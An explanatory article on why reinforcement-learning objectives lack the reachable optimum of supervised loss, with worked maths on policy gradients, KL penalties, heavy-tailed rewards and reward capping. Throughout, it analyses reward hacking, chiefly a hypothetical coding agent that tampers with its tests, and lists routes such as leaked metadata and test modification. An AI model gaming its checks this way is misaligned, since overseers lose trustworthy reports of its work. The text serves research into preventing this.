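# Why reinforcement learning objectives lack the reachable optimum of supervised training

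## Supervised loss, expected reward and reward loopholes

Supervised learning and reinforcement learning both adjust a neural network towards behaviour that its designers want. In supervised learning, the designers supply examples of correct output, and training lowers the loss, which measures how far the network is from reproducing them. In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own output, a person or a program scores it, and training raises the average score. Designers can usually work out the lowest possible loss in advance, and a large network can often get close to it on its training data. Training seldom reaches the best possible average score, which is usually unknown and in some set-ups does not exist.

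Current language models are trained with both supervised learning and reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, they sometimes earn high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Researchers disagree about whether a model's distance from the objective's optimum makes this more or less likely.

### Training on fixed examples

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Write x for a prompt, y for a response, and π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to y after x. If the correct response is y*, the loss on that example is

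L = −log π(y* | x)

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each token contributes its own term. A three-token response with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.36 and a loss of about 1.02 (using natural logarithms), most of it from the middle token. The loss is 6.9 for a response with probability 0.001, 2.3 at 0.1, and zero at 1. It cannot fall below zero because no probability exceeds 1. If the dataset contains two different answers to the same prompt, the model cannot give both probability 1, so the lowest possible average loss is somewhat above zero.

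Training computes the gradient of log π(y* | x), the direction in which a small change to the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) raises that quantity fastest, and takes a small step that way. It repeats this over the dataset. Each step pushes up the probability of the target response y*, even if the model would almost never have produced it by itself. The push isn't weak for such responses, since doubling a probability lowers the loss by 0.69 whether it goes from 0.001 to 0.002 or from 0.4 to 0.8.

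Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies this method to a fixed set of example responses, starting with a model that has already learned to continue ordinary text. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that SFT keeps the loss function from that earlier training and mainly changes the data. Designers also leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to answer questions rather than predict them.

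### Training on scored behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a system without giving it the correct answer. Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat that starts with no knowledge of heating. It switches the heater on and off, receiving a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Over many trials, it becomes more likely to turn the heater on when the room is cold. Its *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation.

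A language model is a policy in this sense, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. One sampled response is a *rollout*. For an agent that runs commands and reads the results, a rollout is the whole episode, which is often scored only once, at the end. The *initial policy* is the model at the start of reinforcement learning. A language model has already been trained extensively by then, unlike the thermostat, which starts by acting at random.

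The quantity that training tries to raise is the *expected reward*:

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)]

Here θ stands for the weights, R(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, and E means the average over prompts from the training set and responses drawn from the policy. For a single prompt, the exact average is the sum of every possible response's score multiplied by its probability. There are too many possible responses to compute this sum, so training software averages the scores of a sample.

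The score is a bare number. A test suite that returns 0 gives no hint of how the program should have differed, so training needs some other way to find a direction for the weights. *Policy gradient* methods find one by a short piece of algebra. The gradient of J is the sum, over responses, of R times the gradient of π. The gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π. The sum therefore becomes an average, over the policy's own responses, of R times the gradient of log π, and sampling can estimate an average. With one refinement, the estimate from B rollouts is

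g = (1/B) Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The term ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the direction in weight space that makes rollout i more likely. Σ adds up the contributions of all B rollouts, and g is the direction of the next step. Aᵢ, the *advantage*, is the rollout's reward minus an average used for comparison, so the update makes above-average rollouts more likely and below-average ones less likely. Subtracting the average makes the estimate less noisy. It does not bias the estimate, because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1, which makes the expected value of ∇ log π zero over the policy's own samples. One common method samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the mean reward of the others. The best-known algorithms, PPO and GRPO, use the same basic update but limit how far the policy can move in one step.

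The supervised step also uses the gradient ∇ log π(y* | x), but its response y* comes from the dataset and has a constant weight of 1. In reinforcement learning, the policy samples the response yᵢ, and the weight depends on the score. Training on samples from the current policy is called *on-policy*. Hasegawa-Johnson writes in *Reward Hacking*, lecture slides from the University of Illinois, that reinforcement learning is slow because it has to try actions many times, but that it can find strategies its teachers did not know. His example is AlphaGo, the Go program that first imitated published games and then improved by playing against versions of itself. In a match against Lee Sedol, it made a move that most observers took for a mistake.

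### Where the stages sit in a language model

A language model first learns to predict large amounts of text in pretraining, and post-training follows. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last two differ in what judges the model's output.

In preference tuning, a second neural network, the *reward model*, usually scores the responses. Designers train it on human comparisons of paired responses, so that the difference between two scores predicts which response people preferred. This training depends only on differences, so the scores have no natural maximum. Designers then train the policy against the reward model with reinforcement learning, commonly adding a KL penalty for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a reference model.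 *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses a learned reward model for open-ended quality, where no program can check the answer, and penalizes over-long responses.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the reward by comparing the model's final number with the known answer or by running unit tests on the model's code. Many set-ups give 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, while others give partial credit for the share of tests passed. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models drop the KL penalty at this stage, partly because a checking program is harder to over-optimise than a learned reward model.

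These stages don't always follow the listed order. DeepSeek R1, the model with the clearest early documentation of large-scale RLVR, went through SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, then RLVR until its results stopped improving, then SFT again on about 800,000 samples, and finally reinforcement learning with a mixture of verifiable and learned rewards. The plateau during RLVR doesn't mean that the model reached the best possible score. For each of the more recent models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, developers trained about ten specialists, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and then merged them into one model.

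### Proxy rewards and loopholes

None of these judges measures exactly what the designers want. A test suite covers only some of the ways a program can fail, and a reward model reproduces only some of what people value. The score used in training is therefore a *proxy reward*. A *loophole* is behaviour that earns high proxy reward without doing the intended task, and *reward hacking* is exploiting one. Hasegawa-Johnson's slides show a pinball player trained by reinforcement learning that got the ball to a scoring switch and then nudged the table forever, so the ball kept passing over the switch.

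*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of the term. It calls a proxy hackable if the proxy and the true objective rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. For example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms that the owner values equally. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, while the owner would prefer the latter. If it rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal arises among the robot's choices of which rooms to clean. But Skalse and colleagues prove that once policies may choose at random, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does or one of the two is constant. The proof shows that these reversals exist, but leaves open whether training would ever move a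 policy along one of them.

For code, the definition can be more concrete. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses two test suites, a proxy suite that supplies the reward and a gold suite held out from training. A solution counts as a hack if it scores above one threshold on the proxy suite and below another on the gold suite. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), coding agents can reach such a result by retrieving the original fix from the project's history, reading leaked metadata, overfitting to the tests they can see, or modifying the tests.

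Reward hacking differs from overfitting, the usual worry in supervised learning. Lambert distinguishes them by which two measurements diverge. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A model that exploits its reward may score well on the proxy even with new examples, yet do the task poorly because the proxy doesn't exactly measure it.

### A coding agent with three responses

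Suppose that a coding agent has to repair a faulty program, and that its reward is the share of ten tests that pass when it has finished. Its possible rollouts fall into three kinds, with invented probabilities under the initial policy:

| Response | Probability | Proxy reward | Intended task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.899 | 0 | not done |
| Honest but incomplete solution | 0.100 | 0.8 | mostly done |
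| Tampering with the tests | 0.001 | 1.0 | not done |

The expected reward is 0.899 × 0 + 0.100 × 0.8 + 0.001 × 1.0 = 0.081, and nearly all of it comes from the honest solutions. A policy that always gave the honest solution would score 0.8, but one that always tampered would score 1.0, the maximum, so the loophole is the optimum of this objective. (A complete repair would also score 1.0, but the example assumes that the agent can't produce one.) The loss for SFT on honest solutions would instead reach zero when the agent always gave the honest solution.

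The example assumes that the grader always accepts tampered tests and gives them a reward of 1.0, but real graders vary. In the hardened coding environment of *The Verification Horizon*, rollouts that tampered with the tests succeeded about 47% of the time, roughly 13 percentage points below the overall rate. Even in the example's weaker environment, the rewards alone do not determine whether training from the example's starting probabilities ends in tampering or in honest work.

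### Two opposed hunches

The answer matters because some arguments about AI risk are based on the behaviour that would score best. Skalse and colleagues cite one, by Turner and others, that reward-maximising behaviour tends to seek power. Applied to the coding agent, this kind of argument predicts tampering. The prediction is informative only if training comes near the optimum. If training stalls at honest solutions, the best-scoring behaviour is a property of the reward function and is little help in predicting what the agent will do.

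My hunch is that the lack of a reachable optimum may make reward loopholes a bigger problem. A supervised model that has nearly fitted its examples has little left to gain, so the updates to its weights shrink. An agent whose reward can still rise continues to be trained towards whatever raises it, which eventually includes loopholes. Lambert calls reinforcement learning "a very strong optimizer" that extracts every available increase in reward from its environment. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that optimisation drives policies into a proxy's blind spots because high scores are easier to get there than through the real task. Anthropic has written that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance. That fits the hunch, though more capable models might also be better at finding loopholes.

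The opposite hunch is that a method that cannot reach its optimum will miss the loopholes there, especially those that the initial policy almost never tries. If so, arguments from the best-scoring behaviour describe an agent that training does not produce. Skalse and colleagues support the premise. They describe convergence to suboptimal policies as a well-known problem in reinforcement learning, and say that one cannot assume an agent will find the optimal policy. But they take little comfort from this, because one cannot rule out sudden improvements either. They cite a simulated running robot for which better optimisation found a cartwheeling gait that beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

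## When a training objective has a best value, and when training can reach it

Both hunches depend on the assumption that reinforcement learning has no optimum within reach. Whether an objective has a best value, whether its designers know that value in advance, and whether training reaches it are separate questions. A maze, for example, has a shortest route, but someone who has just walked in doesn't know how long it is and may never find it. People often confuse these questions when they say that a loss can reach zero but a reward can always go higher.

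An objective has an *attained optimum* if some policy, or some setting of the weights, achieves its best value. If none does, the values may approach a limit without reaching it, or they may grow without bound.

### The floor of a supervised loss

Cross-entropy is the usual name for the supervised loss −log π(y* | x). It cannot fall below zero, so designers know a lower limit before training starts, and a large enough network can get close to that limit by memorising its examples. It never gets all the way. For each option the network computes a number, the *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With two options, the correct one has probability

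p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

where m, the *margin*, is the amount by which its logit exceeds the other's. A margin of 4.6 gives a probability of 0.99 and a loss of 0.01. A margin of 6.9 gives 0.999 and 0.001. Zero loss would take an infinite margin, which no finite weights produce. Strictly speaking, then, supervised training on clean labels has no attained optimum either. It has a limit that designers know and can approach as closely as they like.

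The remaining loss can still matter for long responses. If a model gives each of 500 correct tokens a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01 per token but 5.0 for the whole response, and the model would reproduce that response less than 1% of the time.

Ambiguous data raise the floor. Suppose that the same prompt occurs 100 times in a dataset, 70 times with answer A and 30 times with answer B. A model that gives A the probability q has an average loss of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). This is lowest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At q = 0.9 it is 0.76. The excess of 0.15 is the *KL divergence* from the data to the model, which for two distributions p and q over responses is

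KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

Cross-entropy is the sum of a minimum that depends only on the data and a KL divergence that training can remove. The KL divergence is zero when the model's distribution matches the data's and positive otherwise.

Training can reach the optimum here, since a margin of about 0.85 gives exactly 70/30. But the designers can state the objective's best value only if they know how ambiguous the data are, and nobody knows that precisely for ordinary text. So even in supervised learning, the best value is not always both known and reachable.

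The floor of 0.61 nats applies to the training set only because the prompt repeats. If each prompt occurs once, the network can memorise the answer that came with it, and the training loss can fall towards zero even though answers outside the training set are still split 70/30. On fresh answers, a model that gave answer A a probability of 0.99 would have an average loss of 1.39 nats, more than twice the floor. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* states that low training error carries over in classification when there is enough data and the training and test examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

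Designers of language models don't usually try to reach the lowest possible loss. For example, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained their models for two passes over the human demonstrations before starting reinforcement learning.

### Rewards with and without a maximum

Suppose an agent names a whole number and receives that number as its reward. Whatever it names, a larger number would have given a higher reward, so there is no best policy and no best value. A game without a time limit can also lack a best value, because a pinball player that nudged the table forever would collect unlimited reward.

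A bounded reward can lack a best policy too. Suppose an agent receives 1 − 1/t for stopping at step t, and nothing if it never stops. Stopping at step 10 gives a reward of 0.9, and stopping at step 100 gives 0.99. Stopping one step later is always better, so no stopping time is best. Randomising over stopping times doesn't help, because an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1. Still, the designers know that the limit is 1, and an agent that stops at step 1,000 comes within 0.001 of it. Cross-entropy on clean labels likewise has a known limit that training can approach but not reach. The lack of an attained optimum therefore doesn't by itself separate reinforcement learning from supervised learning.

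In the standard textbook setting, an optimum does exist. The agent moves among finitely many states, chooses among finitely many actions, and receives a reward of at most r_max at each step. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps in the future count for only γ^t of its face value. The total can then be at most

r_max (1 + γ + γ² + …) = r_max / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 this bound is 100 times r_max, so the return is finite even if the agent nudges the pinball table forever. In this setting, a single policy attains the best value from every starting state, a classical result that Cen and Chi (2023) recall in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*.

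The optimum can be lower than this bound. If the agent can collect a reward of 1 only on every second step, its best value with γ = 0.9 is 5.3, while the bound is 10. Designers have to solve the problem to find the optimum. They can do this for a small problem with known rules by working backwards from the values of later states. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^5000 possible responses of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to enumerate.

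The existence of such an optimum doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. Cen and Chi report a proof that policy gradient with a softmax policy converges to the optimal value. The proof assumes that each state-action pair has its own parameter, which is not true of any large neural network, and that the gradients are exact, with no sampling error. Even under these assumptions, the policy reaches the optimum only in the limit, and on some problems getting close takes more steps than any computer could run.

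Pass/fail rewards are closer still to the supervised case. If a checker gives 1 or 0, the expected reward is the average pass rate, which cannot exceed 1. When every training prompt has at least one response that the checker accepts, a policy that always produced accepted responses would score exactly 1. The designers know this ceiling before they start. (Their knowledge depends on the checker. If no response can pass on 3% of the tasks because the answer key is wrong or a test is broken, the ceiling is 0.97, and they may not find out.)

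The two objectives can have the same optimum. If the checker accepts only one response y*, the expected reward on that prompt is π(y* | x), and the supervised loss on the same response is −log π(y* | x). Any change to the weights that improves one improves the other. However, their gradients differ in size when π(y* | x) is small, and training runs with pass/fail rewards often level off below the maximum reward.

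"Unbounded in principle" describes rewards that accumulate without limit and learned scores without a cap, but not the pass/fail rewards that developers use to train reasoning models and coding agents. Pass/fail rewards have a maximum as definite as the minimum of a supervised loss. However, this is the maximum of a proxy for the intended goal, so a coding agent that tampers with its tests reaches it without repairing the program.

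### The optimum under a KL penalty

With the KL penalty that designers usually add when they train against a learned reward model, the objective for one prompt becomes

J_β(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference policy, often the model as it stood after SFT, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty changes the kind of optimum the objective has, and a few lines of algebra show how. Writing both terms as one sum over responses gives

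J_β(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

The bracket equals −β log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)) ). Its denominator is the reference probability scaled up by an exponential of the reward. These scaled weights don't sum to 1, so divide them by their total, Z, to get a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)

Substituting Z π*(y) for the denominator leaves

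J_β(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible value is β log Z, and only π* attains it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives π* in full. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states the last identity for every policy, assuming finitely many responses and a bounded reward. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) treats it as a standard fact. For problems with many steps, *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a discounted version, in which the shortfall is β times a sum of KL divergences over the states the policy visits.

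The coding agent with three responses makes the formula concrete. With its initial policy as the reference, the best policy depends heavily on β:

| β | Wrong answer | Honest solution | Tampering | Best value of J_β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.198 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.929 | 0.069 | 0.577 |
| 0.05 | below 0.001 | 0.647 | 0.353 | 0.707 |
| 0.02 | below 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.862 |

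Tampering earns 0.2 more reward than honest work but is initially 100 times less likely. The factor e^(0.2/β) outweighs that rarity, making tampering more likely than honest work at the optimum, only when β is below about 0.043. An agent exactly at the optimum would tamper about 7% of the time at β = 0.1 and about 35% at β = 0.05. Without the penalty, the optimum is pure tampering. Anyone arguing from "the best-scoring behaviour" therefore has to specify the objective, because the penalised and plain versions of one reward can have opposite optima.

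The identity also makes the objective resemble a supervised one. Cross-entropy exceeds its minimum by KL(data ‖ π), and the penalised reward falls below its maximum by β KL(π ‖ π*). Each gap is zero exactly when the model matches its target distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) builds on this parallel by treating the reference policy as a prior belief and the exponentiated reward as evidence. The updated belief is then π*, which training approximates.

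In supervised learning the designers have samples from the target, but in reinforcement learning they have none from π*. They also don't know the value of the optimum, because Z is a sum over every possible response, so a training curve that has flattened at 0.6 could be at the optimum or well below it.

Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, get round part of this. Since Z is an average under the reference policy, they estimate it by sampling that policy before training. For a pass/fail reward the best value has a simple form,

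V* = β log( 1 − p + p e^(1/β) )

where p is the reference policy's pass rate on the prompt. Given V*, they train the policy to make β log(π/π_ref) equal to r − V* on its own responses, by minimising the squared difference. If the estimate of V* is right, this loss is zero at π*, whichever policy supplied the responses. Reinforcement learning has then become a regression with a known floor.

The estimate works only if the reference policy sometimes succeeds. For a prompt with p = 0.01 and a weak penalty of β = 0.001, the best value is 0.995, which means almost certain success. But eight samples from the reference policy all fail 92% of the time, and the estimate is then 0. With β = 0.5, eight failures cause little error because the true V* is only 0.03. Brantley and colleagues therefore used eight samples and β = 0.5 for the estimate, and β = 0.001 in the loss. This is a sensible compromise,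 but the guarantee of zero loss at the optimum requires the same β throughout, so it doesn't strictly cover the runs they report. Their proof that the method learns a near-optimal policy also requires every problem's pass rate under the reference policy to stay above some positive minimum.

The new loss reduced training time more than it improved results. Brantley and colleagues used it to train a model with seven billion parameters on high-school competition mathematics, and the model's score on a standard test of 500 problems rose from 62.8% to 76.2%. PPO reached 74.4% and GRPO 73.2%, but each took about 20 hours, compared with 11 for the new method. If the main obstacle were that ordinary reinforcement learning lacks a loss with a minimum of zero, using one should have brought a larger gain over PPO and GRPO. The evidence is indirect, since these are scores on new problems and the models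 are small, but it suggests that the main obstacle is something else.

Zhang's method also fits the equation for π* by least squares, but its reference policy is whichever recent copy of the model produced the data. The optimum, where the loss is zero, is therefore the best single improvement on that copy, and it changes each time a newer copy becomes the reference. Zhang's exact results also assume that the network can represent the target policy.

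### When the penalised objective has no optimum

Everything above relied on Z being finite. Z is always finite if the reward has an upper limit, but a learned reward may have none. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study rewards with *heavy tails*, meaning that the probability of a score above x falls more slowly than any exponential decay as x increases. In symbols, e^(tx) P(r > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t, where r is the score of a response from the reference policy.

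Such a reward makes Z infinite, because the average of e^(r/β) is at least e^(x/β) P(r > x) for every x, and with heavy tails that product can be arbitrarily large. So no π* exists, however strong the penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any target score, however high, and any KL allowance, however small, some policy beats the target within the allowance.

Their construction moves a small probability c/t onto responses that score above t, which adds at least about c to the average score. Suppose that scores above t occur with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy. To add 10 to the average with t = 10,000, the policy has to produce these responses once in a thousand attempts, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.02. With t = 1,000,000, the divergence falls to about 0.0003. The KL penalty is small because the policy behaves like the reference policy in at least 99.9% of attempts.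 If the extreme scores are errors of the reward model, users therefore gain nothing from the higher average.

The theorem shows that these policies exist but does not show whether training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would grow together during training. They also point out that a model with a limited response length has finitely many responses, so its scores have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. A real reward could at most resemble a heavy-tailed one over the range that matters. The optimum would then exist but might be too large to help decide when to stop training.

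Open reward models do not seem to be like this. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model, and the scores looked roughly normal, which means light tails. Scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for high-scoring strings with a method others had developed to break safety training. The best string they found scored about 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the space, and both reward models they examined were small by current standards, so the results are reassuring about those models but weak evidence about others.

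### Learned rewards that keep rising

Light tails do not make a learned reward safe to maximise. The reward model is itself a supervised model. Liu, Shi and Sun, in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, give its usual loss on a pair of responses as −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the score of the response that people preferred, r_l is the score of the other, and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). This is two-option cross-entropy with the score difference as its margin. Again, the loss approaches its minimum of zero only as the margin goes to infinity, so fitting clean comparisons ever more closely pushes the scores further apart and leaves the learned reward with no upper bound.

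A low loss on the comparisons also doesn't guarantee a good optimum for the policy. In a 2025 ICML paper, Lukas and his co-authors proved that a reward model can be accurate on average over its training data and still have a best policy that is bad by the true reward. This can happen even if the reward model is wrong only about responses that were rare in the data, since errors there hardly affect its loss. Their example is a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests. If harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space almost never occurred in the comparisons, the reward model could score them highly with almost no increase in its loss, and the policy might then learn to write that way. A small enough error does rule this out when the data cover every possibility, but the rarer the rarest case is, the smaller the error must be, which makes the guarantee useless for language. This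 worst-case analysis shows that such reward models can fit the data, but not how often training produces them.

Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward behaves as a policy optimises a proxy. People's judgments were too expensive to collect at that scale, so a reward model with six billion parameters played the part of the true reward. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained proxy models of between three million and three billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning with PPO or by *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The proxy score kept rising. The true score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curve

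R(d) = d (a − b log d)

fitted the true score under reinforcement learning, for constants a and b that depended on the reward model. The curve peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and is back at its starting value at log d = a/b. In terms of KL divergence, a policy that moves about 7.4 times as far as the peak has lost everything it gained. The same form also fits losses that train directly on preference pairs in the supervised manner, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

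In this setting, failing to reach the proxy's optimum is a benefit, because the policy that people would choose lies partway up the proxy's curve and training has to stop there. A KL penalty did stop it, but only acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues found the same true score with the penalty as without it at any given distance from the initial policy, though they warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings. Larger policies didn't over-optimise more. The true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with six billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

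These results seem to conflict with another theorem of Kwa and colleagues. If the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Since the open reward models looked light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of the true reward, and that the responses a reward model overrates tend to be bad. That fits the emoji example, where the overrated answers were harmful.

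More comparisons move the peak, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true rewards of the possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no method can raise the average true reward by more than

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

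where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The formula also suggests how far to optimise: the KL budget should grow like log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks fitting the proxy's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The square root of log M fitted the peak true reward well, with R² between 0.95 and 0.99, though log M did about equally well for the smallest proxies. One of their two methods approximates π* without training a policy, by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses by the exponential of their proxy scores. The data therefore limit the true reward even at the penalised optimum,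 so imperfect training isn't the cause. They haven't tested this law with policy training, where it may differ, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement.

### Putting a ceiling on the reward

If unlimited scores are part of the problem, designers can cap them. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the learned score r with σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a response from the reference policy. The result lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the probability that the reward model would prefer the new response to the reference. A response that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5. One that scores 5 points higher gets 0.993, and any further increase in score adds almost nothing. The reward therefore flattens near its maximum, as cross-entropy does near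 its floor.

They trained a two-billion-parameter model with PPO for one pass over the prompts and used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare its responses with those of the SFT model. With a correction for length, a model no better than the SFT model would win 50% of the comparisons.

| Reward that PPO maximised | Win rate against the SFT model |
|---|---|
| Learned score, unchanged | 0.1% |
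| Score divided by its running standard deviation, after subtracting the mean | 0.03% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0% |
| Log of σ, which has an upper limit but no lower one | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 | 67.0% |
| σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8% |

The rewards with a fixed range did best. Clipping is probably not an exception, because its range seems to follow the running mean and would then rise with the scores, leaving them uncapped in the long run. Averaging the weights of five reward models also worked, reaching 60.7% without a cap on the score, which suggests that a more accurate proxy can provide much of the same benefit.

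Fu and colleagues attribute much of the cap's benefit to its effect on the *critic*, a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward. Very large rewards make the critic's predictions erratic, and the policy then takes steps that are too big. In one run with a nine-billion-parameter model, the uncapped score first rose while response quality fell, and then the score collapsed too. An uncapped reward can thus keep a policy from maximising even the proxy. The benefit was smaller for GRPO, which has no critic, and one of the four base models tested, Qwen3-4B-Base, didn't collapse with or without the cap. The cap also did little to improve a run's best checkpoint, and mainly gave designers a longer period in which to stop training.

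A cap can introduce its own error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward, profit, is itself heavy-tailed. If its rewards were clipped, the agent would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

A cap also doesn't change the ranking of single responses. Because σ always increases, the response with the highest learned score still has the highest capped score, so it remains the best response even if it exploits a loophole. The cap does reduce the extra reward for going from a good response to the loophole. The test suite already caps the coding agent's reward, but tampering is still the optimum without a KL penalty.

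## Why the policy gradient barely moves rare behaviour

Without a KL penalty, the coding agent would score highest by always tampering with its tests, but its initial policy tampers only once in a thousand attempts, so a training run may go a long time without sampling any tampering. Even if the training software could compute the gradient exactly by summing over every possible response, so that tampering counted in every update, the agent would still learn honest work first and stay with it for a very long time. This happens because of the way the softmax function turns logits into probabilities.

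### How fast each logit moves

Give each of the agent's three kinds of response its own logit. Write z_a for the logit of response a, r_a for its reward, and V for the current average reward, Σ π_b r_b. Raising z_a increases π_a at the rate π_a(1 − π_a) and reduces every other probability π_b at the rate π_a π_b. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

∂V/∂z_a = π_a r_a − π_a Σ π_b r_b = π_a (r_a − V)

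When training follows the exact gradient, each response's logit changes at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage, r_a − V. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) derives the same formula for problems with many states, with an extra factor for how often the policy visits each state.

For a supervised example of response a, the corresponding rate is the derivative of log π_a, which is 1 − π_a. At the start of training, V is 0.081 and the rates are:

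| Response | Probability | Advantage | Logit's rate under policy gradient | Logit's rate with a supervised example of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.899 | −0.081 | −0.0728 | 0.101 |
| Honest solution | 0.100 | 0.719 | 0.0719 | 0.900 |
| Tampering | 0.001 | 0.919 | 0.0009 | 0.999 |

Tampering has the largest advantage, yet the honest solution's logit rises about 78 times faster. Supervised training pushes hardest on the rarest response.

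This gap is self-reinforcing. With exact gradients and steps of size 1, the agent gives the honest solution 99% of the time after about 75 steps. The probability of tampering first rises slightly, to about 0.0017, because wrong answers lose probability to both tampering and the honest solution. As the honest logit rises further above the others, the probability of tampering falls to about 0.0003 by step 75 and about 0.00002 after 75,000 steps. By then the average reward is almost 0.8, so the honest solution has almost no advantage left, while tampering still has an advantage of 0.2. But the tampering logit grows at only 0.2 times a tiny probability, so tampering takes over only after about 290,000 steps.

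| Training | Steps until tampering passes 50% |
|---|---|
| Supervised, on an example of tampering | 5 |
| Policy gradient, if honest solutions earned 0 | about 580 |
| Policy gradient, with honest solutions earning 0.8 | about 290,000 |

The difference between the first two rows comes from rarity alone, and the rest comes from competition with a more common response that also scores well. The effect of competition grows quickly as tampering becomes rarer. If the initial policy tampered once in 10,000 attempts, the last figure would be about 29 million.

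A common response gains on a rare one even when both earn the same reward. For two such responses to one prompt, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give the rate

d/dt log(π₁/π₂) = (π₁ − π₂)(1 − V)

for a pass/fail reward, which is positive whenever response 1 is the likelier one. Suppose that the agent could produce a complete repair 10% of the time and tampered 0.1% of the time, with a reward of 1 for each. By the time 99% of its rollouts passed, the ratio of repairs to tampering would have grown from 100 to about 3,000. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the ratio would still be 100, because that optimum multiplies equally rewarded responses by the same factor. Here, policy-gradient training from a good start ends with less tampering than the penalised optimum contains.

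### Expected reward and likelihood

With a pass/fail reward, the expected reward on a given prompt is the probability p that the policy passes, so reinforcement learning follows the gradient ∇p. Maximum likelihood, the principle behind the supervised loss, would raise log p, whose gradient is (1/p)∇p. At a pass rate of 1%, the likelihood gradient is 100 times larger.

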